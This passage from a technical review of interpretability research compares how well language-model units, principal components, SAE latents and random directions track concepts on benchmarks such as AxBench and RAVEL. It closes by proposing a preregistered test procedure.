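| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

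Adaptive PCA is the fairer comparison because an SAE also uses different directions for different tokens. Suppose one token has scores of 3 and 1 on two components, and another has scores of 1 and 3. If only one score is kept per token, fixed PCA must use the same component for both tokens and loses half of their total squared length. Adaptive PCA keeps the 3 for both and loses only a tenth. In the nine models, adaptive PCA closes between 23% and 57% of the gap between fixed PCA and the standard SAE.

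The comparison is still uneven. In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE chooses from 16,384 directions and adaptive PCA from about 4,096. The choice carries information about the token, which would take about 600 bits to record for the SAE, 470 for adaptive PCA and none for fixed PCA. On the other hand, the standard SAE has to use some of its 64 latents to represent the first component, which doesn't count towards PCA's limit. This matters most in Qwen-2.5-7B, where removing that component lowers the SAE's error from 0.32 to 0.21. Delisle and Tan calculated these figures on activations from the SAEs' training data, but memorisation doesn't explain the gap, since the Llama SAE's error on new text was almost the same, at 0.26.

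Even with these differences, the SAE's advantage is large enough to show that SAEs are the better tool for this job. It also fits the idea that activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large overlapping set. But it is weak evidence about whether any one component carries a concept, since a component could track formality perfectly even if the other 63 rebuilt the rest of the vector badly.

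### Describing what a direction tracks

An automated interpretability score measures how well one language model can use another model's short description of a direction to predict the direction's activity on new text. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scored these predictions by their correlation with the actual activity. In newer versions of the score, the model usually predicts only whether the direction is active in a given passage.

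The 2023 study compared SAE latents in Pythia-70M with units, random directions, principal components and ICA directions. The latents scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to recognise from their effect on the output, which the describing model isn't shown. Some latents scored badly even in layer 1. Of the first five in the dictionary, one for the letter "W" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

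ICA finds no more directions than the space has dimensions, but at least in that layer, its directions were about as easy to describe as those in the SAE's larger dictionary. ICA often favours directions along which most values are close to zero and a few are large, so its directions may have done well for the same reason as the SAE's.

These scores probably favour sparse directions. A description that names one concept can't score higher than the direction's correlation with that concept. If activations varied equally in every direction, the unit with a cosine of 0.2 to the sentiment direction would score at most 0.2 for the description "positive sentiment", even though it would easily pass a rotation test. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced negative values with zero for units and random directions, so an axis with praise at one end and complaint at the other would have been scored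 on only one end.

The yes-or-no version needs passages in which a direction is inactive. A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher would have to choose a cutoff, and the score would depend on it. The descriptions may also favour narrow features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, note that the automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, often concern individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A broad axis is more likely to need an abstract description.

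The choice of language model matters too. Delisle and Tan had two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, take turns describing latents and testing the descriptions. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the testing model ranks a passage that activates the latent above one that doesn't. For the 100 latents with the largest effects on GPT-2, the score was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and 0.67 when Mistral did. For randomly chosen latents in Gemma-2-2B, AUROC dropped from 0.83 to 0.71 when the passages that didn't activate the latent activated a similar one instead. Many descriptions evidently identify the general area of a latent's meaning but don't distinguish the latent from similar ones.

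Ease of description is a more direct test than reconstruction of whether axes carry concepts, because a concept has to be something people can name. But an axis with a low score, like the apostrophe unit, isn't necessarily arbitrary, even though it has no clean label.

### Detecting a concept

AxBench tests directions against labelled text, without describing them first. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the descriptions of existing SAE latents for two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote passages expressing it as positive examples. Each method could use 144 labelled examples, and the researchers tested it on about 72 others. Some of the negative test examples used a related word in a different sense, so that a method couldn't succeed just by recognising the word.

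The simplest supervised method subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

$$w = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

This difference in means detected concepts as well as any other method. The table gives averages over two layers in each model, along with the steering scores discussed below.

| Method | Source of the direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
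|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None, only written instructions | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trained on labels to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | The latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | The latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
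| PCA | First component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | None, only the words of the text | 0.914 | – |

PCA came last among these methods at detection, but this was a poor test of intrinsic axes. For each concept, Wu and colleagues subtracted the average of the positive examples, then computed a new component from them. In the example with four words, they would run PCA on "dog" and "bird" alone to find an axis for animals. Subtracting the average removes what the two words have in common, and the only axis left separates dog from bird. Some of the signal can survive in real passages, because they contain many tokens and some are more relevant to the concept than others. They also tried including the negative examples and found no significant difference.

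Massive activations may have contributed to PCA's low score, since a component that mainly measures the length of the vector would detect almost any concept poorly. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, and choosing the wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

With the same SAE dictionary, choosing the latent using labelled examples instead of its description raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The principal components were not selected this way. A comparable test would compute the components once for the whole model, then use the same 144 examples to pick the best one for each concept. AxBench doesn't test single units either, so it doesn't show how well the best unit would have done.

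Word counts scored nearly as well as the labelled SAE latents without using anything inside the model, so vocabulary alone identifies most of the concepts. A method can therefore do well at detection on AxBench without representing anything more abstract than the words in the passage.

These results are strong evidence that labelled examples give better detectors than automatically described latents, even when the concepts come from the latents' own descriptions. They provide almost no evidence about whether Gemma's own axes carry those concepts.

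### Steering towards a concept

To test steering, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the model's activations while it answered an ordinary instruction. A language model then gave the answer between 0 and 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by producing nonsense that mentions the concept.

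Prompting was by far the best method, but it has an advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions. Among the simple directions, the difference in means did better than SAE latents, which did better than PCA, though all of these scores were low. PCA's average score was less than two-thirds of that for SAE latents, but PCA won 43% of direct comparisons with them, counting ties as half a win.

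The linear classifier was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, behind even PCA. A direction can separate examples accurately by using differences that have little effect on what the model writes. Some principal components may affect the output even though they detect concepts poorly.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because their latents had poor labels. They relabelled latents for Gemma-2-9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic. For each post, they recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active. They then matched latents to tags, discarded tags with too few posts, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum that also seemed likely to affect the output.

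Several forums yielded latents that steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and had scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench, but prompting still worked better. Randomly sampled latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so the improvement probably came from the new labels and the selection of latents rather than from a difference in scoring.

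But Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball" are simpler concepts than many automatic descriptions, and prompting also improved with them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap between prompting and SAEs narrowed on the concept score in particular, which easier labels don't fully explain. They also kept only the best matches, so their result describes the most useful latents in a dictionary, not typical ones.

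Jørgensen and Hansen's work makes AxBench weaker evidence against both SAEs and dense axes. If a better label can make a poor SAE direction competitive, PCA's low score may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose and assigned its components. Jørgensen and Hansen matched only SAE latents to tags, but the same approach could work for units and principal components if researchers considered both ends of each axis.

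### Do easily described latents steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score based on AxBench, then compared the rankings by these two scores using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

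The rank correlation ($\tau_b$) between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, where $\tau_b$ was 0.54. With about 520 or 820 active latents, it was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero.

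To find better latents to steer with, Wang and colleagues then amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing the latents with the largest changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B and roughly doubled it in the other two models. The improvement was unrelated to interpretability ($\tau_b$ = −0.07).

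Wang and colleagues conclude from this that interpretability and usefulness diverge among the most effective latents. The figure doesn't quite support that, because it compares interpretability with how much an SAE gained from selection, not with how well it steered afterwards. An SAE that was already good at steering would have less to gain. The 0.298 is more informative, but it compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't establish whether the easily described latents within one SAE steer better than the others.

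Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that they might. When they dropped the step that estimates a latent's effect on the output and relied only on how well the latent matched a tag, steering became only modestly worse. They also found little difference between sparser and denser SAEs, contrary to what Wang and colleagues' results suggest.

These studies don't justify dismissing an axis as useless because its interpretability score is low. But all the evidence comes from SAEs, and the relationship between interpretability and usefulness could be stronger or weaker for units and principal components.

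### Locating the variables a model uses

A stricter test replaces one piece of information inside the model and checks that nothing else changes. Cunningham and colleagues tried this on sentences where the model must predict who receives something. They changed the recipient's name, then copied the values of selected directions from the new sentence into the original. In Pythia-410M, editing SAE latents reproduced the new sentence's predictions with fewer and smaller changes than editing principal components did.

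A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty also needed more changes than the SAE, so a larger number of directions doesn't explain the SAE's advantage. However, the reconstruction errors of sparser dictionaries limited how closely they could match the new predictions.

Grammatical number gives a simpler case. Delisle and Tan took pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied the values of five SAE latents from one to the other to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". As a control, they copied the values from a sentence in which only a different noun had changed, which should not affect the preference. In Gemma-2-2B, copying all five latents worked in 65% of cases and copying just one worked in 64%, so the other four added almost nothing. In Pythia-1.4B, copying the latents with the largest overall effects never worked,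 but excluding those aligned with the first component raised the success rate to 32%, whether one latent or five were copied.

At the layers studied, a single direction can therefore produce most of the effect that five have on whether the verb is singular or plural. The SAE and the choice of latents both helped to find that direction, so the result doesn't show that a unit or principal component lies close to it.

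In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of methods on Llama2-7B. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. To find where the model holds a city's continent, for example, they replace part of its activation vector for Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French.

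They call the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes Cause, and the share in which other attributes stay the same Iso. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

| Method | What it replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Components that a classifier picks | 39.5% | 39.1% |
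| SAE | Latents that a classifier picks | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | A subspace trained on attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over units | Units chosen by training on Cause | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Mask over units, multi-task | Units chosen by training on Cause and Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | A subspace trained on Cause | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, multi-task | A subspace trained on Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

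Principal components did no better than replacing the entire vector. SAE latents scored eight or nine points higher, even though the SAE's reconstruction errors can disturb the model's answers, a problem that PCA doesn't have. The comparison is reasonably fair because in both cases a classifier used the same attribute labels to choose the directions.

An average near 50% is hard to interpret. If the model already answers every question correctly, an intervention with no effect scores close to 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, averaging about 50%. A method that changes the right attribute half of the time and disturbs the others half of the time gets the same average. The gap between PCA and SAEs therefore shows only that the SAE latents averaged higher across the two measures, not that they isolated the attributes.

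Plain units outperformed both PCA and SAEs on this benchmark. This fits the finding that small sets of neurons can account for a model's behaviour, although the units here belong to the residual stream. The comparison also confounds the choice of axes with the method of selecting them. The mask over units was learned directly from the effects of interventions, while the PCA and SAE directions were found without labels, and a classifier was used only to choose among them.

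Comparing the mask with DAS is more useful for judging the native axes. Both methods train on the same interventions, but the mask can select only whole units, whereas DAS can use a subspace at any angle. With multi-task training, DAS scored 6 points higher on new entities and 12 points higher on new prompts, so restricting the search to the native axes lowers the score. De Varda and colleagues also found that the best rotation outscored the native basis. But Huang and colleagues didn't try the mask on randomly rotated axes, so their results don't show whether the native units are better than arbitrary ones.

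These variables also took up more than one axis. Multi-task DAS did well with subspaces of about 160 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 4%. Attributes such as a city's country have many possible values, so there is no reason to expect a single axis to hold them all. A property with two values, such as grammatical number, is a much more natural candidate for a single axis.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the methods, including all five supervised ones. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. Continent and language, however, could be separated. If the model represents two concepts together, an axis that mixes them may describe that representation accurately, and a method that separated them cleanly would impose a distinction that isn't in the model.

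## Designing a test that could settle the question

The comparisons so far did not give every kind of axis the same chance. A fairer test would choose the candidate axes in advance and put random directions through the same steps.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

A model's units may be arbitrary axes, no better at tracking concepts than random directions. They may be partly meaningful, tracking some concepts better than random directions do, even though each unit also responds to other things. Or they may match concepts fully, with a separate unit for each.

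| Test | Arbitrary | Partly meaningful | Fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | Scores stay the same | Scores fall, but the best rotation beats the native axes | Scores fall sharply, and no rotation beats the native axes |
| New kind of text | A unit's label holds up no better than a rotated axis's label | Some labels hold up, others change | Every label holds up |
| New training seed | Matched units are no more alike than matched rotated axes | Matched units are somewhat more alike | Each concept has its own unit in every seed |
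| Intervention | Same effect on the concept as a random direction | Larger effect on the concept, with side effects | The concept changes and little else does |

Almost any result falls between the two extremes, so the middle hypothesis needs a number before it can fail. One option is to measure how far the native score $s$ has moved from the random score towards the best one:

$$P = \frac{s_{\text{native}} - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{random}}}.$$

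Arbitrary axes give $P = 0$, and fully matched axes give $P = 1$. A researcher could decide in advance, for example, to call the axes partly meaningful only if $P$ lies between 0.1 and 0.8 in every seed. These cutoffs are a matter of judgement, but choosing them afterwards would let both sides claim that the same result supports them. The best rotation should be the same for all the concepts.

Principal components need a different baseline. If someone rotates the activation vectors and runs PCA again, the components rotate with them and every score stays the same. The components have to be compared instead with random axes inside the space they span, and that comparison depends on their variances. If one retained component has a variance of 10 and another has a variance of 1, an axis halfway between them has a correlation of 0.95 with the larger component, so it would seem to carry the same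 concept. Rescaling both components to equal variance before rotating them lowers that correlation to 0.71.

### Searching 4,096 axes

Suppose someone labels 1,000 texts by tossing a coin and looks for the unit that best predicts the labels. For any one unit, the correlation is close to zero, with a typical error of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. But the chance that at least one of $m$ independent units exceeds a correlation of $t$ in either direction is

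$$1 - \big(1 - 2\,\Phi(-t\sqrt{n})\big)^m,$$

where $n$ is the number of texts and $\Phi(-z)$ is the share of a bell curve lying more than $z$ standard deviations below its mean. With 4,096 units and $t = 0.12$, this is about 45%, so the best unit will typically have a correlation of about 0.12 with pure noise. Some 205 units would also pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Real units are not independent, but that helps less than one might expect, since even 100 independent axes would give a best correlation of about 0.09.

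Held-out scoring removes this kind of luck. If the researcher chooses the unit using 600 of the texts, the best chance correlation rises to about 0.16, because there are fewer texts. On the other 400, the same unit's expected correlation is zero, with a typical error of 0.05. This works only if the two groups are separate. De Varda and colleagues kept both sentences of each grammatical pair in the same group, and with the brain data they held out whole passages, because neighbouring sentences share content.

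A unit can pass this check without being special, and only a comparison with the rotated baseline would reveal this. Even if a model's sentiment direction were unrelated to its units, the closest unit would have a cosine of about 0.06 with it, and with enough texts this weak match would also show up on new data.

The rotated axes also have to follow the same matching rule as the native axes. In the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, all the units rise and fall together. If only positive correlations count as matches, rotated axes have an unfair advantage, because some of them point the opposite way and can match targets that no native unit can.

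Testing many axes calls for a further correction if the aim is to list the meaningful ones. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a method from statistics called knockoffs. It creates a synthetic copy of each candidate that has the same correlations with the other candidates but adds no information about the label. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together, and each original gets the score

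$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight on the copy. A useless candidate is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 latents for sentiment. Seven of the top ten were active on more than half of the inputs, although none of the known classes of dense latent concerns sentiment. However, starting with the most active latents favoured dense ones.

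The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. It may also reject a latent that tracks sentiment well if another latent carries the same information. The same procedure would suit units, since Pythia-70M has only 512 per layer, few enough to test without discarding any. It would still need a rotated baseline, because knockoffs test whether a candidate is related to the label, not whether the native axes are better than others.

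### Concepts that nobody would recognise

Some patterns that look meaningful appear for any set of concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* described two patterns in Gemma's output vectors after whitening. The vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". The vectors for groups such as mammals, birds and fish also formed the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions.

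*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with emotions and with five lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense lists produced the same patterns. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. A later version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, calls the original results "trivially true" in spaces with many dimensions.

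A short calculation shows why. Suppose whitening has made the vectors for "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" perpendicular, each with length 1. Call them $t$, $p$ and $j$, and let the vector for the whole group be their average, $g = (t + p + j)/3$. Then

$$g \cdot (t - g) = g \cdot t - g \cdot g = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

The group's vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between a member and the group, whatever the words mean. Whitening cannot make a whole vocabulary exactly perpendicular, because there are more tokens than dimensions. But random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma-2B's, where the typical cosine between two of them is only about 0.02. The simplex is no more informative, since any three points not on one line form a triangle.

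The critique shows that these patterns are not evidence of a hierarchy of animals in Gemma, though Gemma may still have one. A test of axes should include nonsense lists for the same reason. Nothing connects the words in such a list, so a unit that seems to track the list should fail on held-out members. If it succeeds, something other than a shared concept is affecting the result, such as a difference between lists in how long or rare the words are.

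### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

An axis in an untrained network cannot carry anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the latent.

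In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores distinguished them better in small models, which agrees with an earlier finding for one-layer transformers. Only one control brought the scores close to chance. In it, Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, so "Tuesday" in one sentence had nothing in common with "Tuesday" in the next.

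This suggests that a network with random weights can produce easily described latents because it still represents the same word consistently. To see how far latents depended on single words, the researchers measured the entropy of each latent's activity:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but the randomised ones did not show this growth and usually had lower values. High entropy is not proof of abstraction, though, because the control with changing vectors had high entropy throughout.

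Researchers testing intrinsic axes should also run every test on a randomised copy of the model, and should choose concepts that can't be identified from a single word. The rotation test has already passed a version of the randomised-copy control, since the gap between native and rotated axes was close to zero before training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B but froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values. In a third version, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

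| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of one latent at detecting a concept | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The figures come from two SAE designs and several levels of sparsity, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs on the standard measures. For reconstruction and editing, this holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, whose directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training pushes it toward. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of only 0.02.

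The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent to a rotated baseline for detection, because it reads the activations along random directions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so its latents kept about three-quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. The best of many random directions can therefore detect a broad concept fairly well.

### A second corpus and blind labelling

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggested a clear label for the unit, but the three labels were unrelated.

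Other units behaved the same way. Two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of an axis or a random draw. The table shows the results for four collections of text.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

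Blind labelling is necessary because in more than half of the random draws, at least one person saw a pattern that was only due to chance. The random directions were as easy to label as the units, so a coherent list of top sentences is no evidence for the native axes. With so few sets, however, the study could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The top sentences on almost any axis therefore come from a cluster of similar sentences, and that cluster differs between collections. Unusual sentences also contribute. The most distant 1% of the Quora questions made up 48% of that collection's top examples, but the illusion remained after the researchers excluded them.

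They also found trends that held across collections. For 915 common tokens, they sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's value and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of unit–token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. About 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections, compared with about 0.06% if the trends in different collections were unrelated.

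Some of BERT's units therefore track something stable, though the tokens were often ordinary ones such as quotation marks, "can" and "is". Two of the collections also came from Wikipedia, which makes agreement between them more likely. The researchers did not repeat this analysis on random directions, so the results do not show that the units are privileged.

Mixing several sources into one sample is a weaker safeguard than testing each separately. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, a mixed collection of text, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the collection. As the paper acknowledges, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text. A stricter test would settle the label on one corpus and score it on another, using passages from the whole range of values. The people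 who write the labels should see units, components, rotated axes and random draws in mixed order, and other people should use those labels to predict values on new text.

### Testing effects on the model

An axis may track a concept in every corpus even if the model never uses it. Interventions can test this, but they can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of the activation vector from one input to another. Patching along a direction $v$ from input $A$ to input $B$ gives

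$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v^\top x_A - v^\top x_B\big)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues showed that the output can change as expected even if the model doesn't store the concept along $v$. Suppose inputs $A$ and $B$ differ along one direction that has no effect on the output, and have the same value along a second direction that can affect it. Let their coordinates on these two directions be (1, 0) for $A$ and (−1, 0) for $B$. Patching along the first direction alone has no effect on the output, and patching along the second alone replaces a zero with a zero, so neither can transfer the concept.

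We can also patch along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The inputs differ by $\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to $B$ and turns it into (0, 1). This raises the second value from 0 to 1, which neither input produced. The output may then change exactly as if the patch had copied the concept, even though the patch created a pathway that the model wasn't using.

The researchers found this in GPT-2-style tasks where the model must work out which of two people receives something. A search for effective directions found one in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP neurons are especially prone to this because $W_2$ maps them to fewer outputs. With 14,336 neurons and 4,096 outputs, at least 10,240 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that seems to carry the information the model uses, and argue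 that patching the residual stream is less likely to mislead.

Units and principal components are safer in one respect, because nobody chose them for their effect on the output. But a principal component of the neurons' activations could still combine a part that has no effect on the output with a part that is normally inactive. A researcher can check by splitting the axis into the part that $W_2$ removes and the part it passes on. If the part it passes on no longer tracks the concept by itself, the patch's success was probably an illusion.

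For steering, the comparison with random directions is fair if every direction has the same length and the vectors move the same distance. Ablation, which replaces an axis's value with its average, has the same problem as Guda's scrambling because it moves the vectors further along directions with more variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a component that accounts for 5% of the variance has about 205 times the variance of an average direction.

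A random mixture of other components can sometimes supply a direction with the same variance. No perpendicular direction can match the first component, however, so the researcher has to match the movement instead:

$$x' = x - \big(v^\top(x-\mu)\big)\,u,$$

where $v$ is the axis under test and $u$ is a random direction of length 1. This moves every vector exactly as far as ablating $v$ would. It may also push vectors outside their normal range along $u$, which makes the control harsher than a matched mixture, so it is worth reporting both.

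If steering along a supposed sentiment axis also changes the topic or makes the text ungrammatical, the axis does not carry sentiment alone. To detect such side effects, the researcher should score the other concepts under the same intervention and measure the model's prediction loss on ordinary text. An ablation with no effect proves little if later layers compensate for it. An effect is not sufficient evidence either, as the context-binding latents showed, so the tests on labelled text are still needed.

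### Building a model with known factors

We don't know which features a model should have learned from natural text, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors by adding up known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%. All four mainly found the most common features. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the true directions.

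This experiment can't settle the question about intrinsic axes. Its features were independent, with no broad categories above narrow ones, and their directions were random, so there was no reason to expect a unit to match any of them. Saxe and colleagues' theory does include broad and narrow categories, but it describes a linear network trained without Adam. A game offers a more natural test, because the state of the board is always known. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess than from one with random weights.

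A more direct test would be to train small transformers on an artificial language with both kinds of factor. Each text could be about animals or plants (the coarse factor) and a particular species (the fine factor), with tense chosen independently. In one version of the language, the coarse factor would influence 30% of the words and tense 5%. A second version would swap these shares. If the leading component follows the coarse factor in both versions, breadth of meaning matters regardless of how many words the factor affects. If it switches to tense in the second version, it is following whichever factor affects more words.

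A researcher could train several seeds with Adam and several with plain gradient descent to test whether any match between units and factors depends on the training algorithm. Training models with fewer units than there are factors would test whether the match persists under superposition. The researcher would first have to confirm that each model learned the factors, because the answer key describes only the language, which a model may have learned incompletely. A match would show that training can produce meaningful axes, but not how often it does so on natural text.

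### A procedure to run

The following procedure would work on an open model with several training seeds, such as Pythia-160M.

1. Choose the layers, about 20 real concepts and 20 nonsense lists. Write down the smallest gap and the range of $P$ that will count as partly meaningful.
2. Collect labelled texts from at least three corpora and keep related texts in the same group. The gaps between native and rotated axes have been about 0.02 to 0.05, so aim for 10,000 test items per concept, which gives a typical error of 0.01.
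3. Remove tokens with extreme activations. Compute the principal components from unlabelled text, and keep those that reappear in a second sample.
4. On the training texts from one corpus, match each concept to its best unit and its best component. Score the matches on held-out texts from that corpus and from the others.
5. Repeat step 4 with 199 random rotations. If the native score beats them all, the chance of this happening with arbitrary axes is 1 in 200 for one planned comparison. Correct for the number of concepts before naming individual units.
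6. Find the best shared rotation and calculate $P$. Repeat the whole analysis on a second seed and on a randomised copy of the model.
7. Have people label the best units and components blind, mixed with rotated axes and random draws.
8. Steer and ablate the best matches, compare them with matched random directions, and measure the side effects.

The claim that all units are arbitrary would fail if native units outperformed the rotated ones on new corpora and in both seeds, but not in the randomised copy. Even one unit would be enough if its advantage survived the correction for testing multiple concepts. If intervening on that unit also had a larger effect than intervening on matched random directions, this would show that the model uses it.

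The claim that units are partly meaningful would fail if their advantage disappeared on new text or was just as large for the nonsense lists. A gap too small to distinguish from zero would count against this claim only if the test had enough items to detect a gap of the size chosen in step 1. The claim that units fully match concepts would fail if one shared rotation did much better on held-out text, or if steering along the best units regularly changed other concepts.

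Principal components could pass even if units failed, so they should be evaluated separately. The case for them would be weak if they tracked concepts no better than random mixtures of the same components after rescaling.
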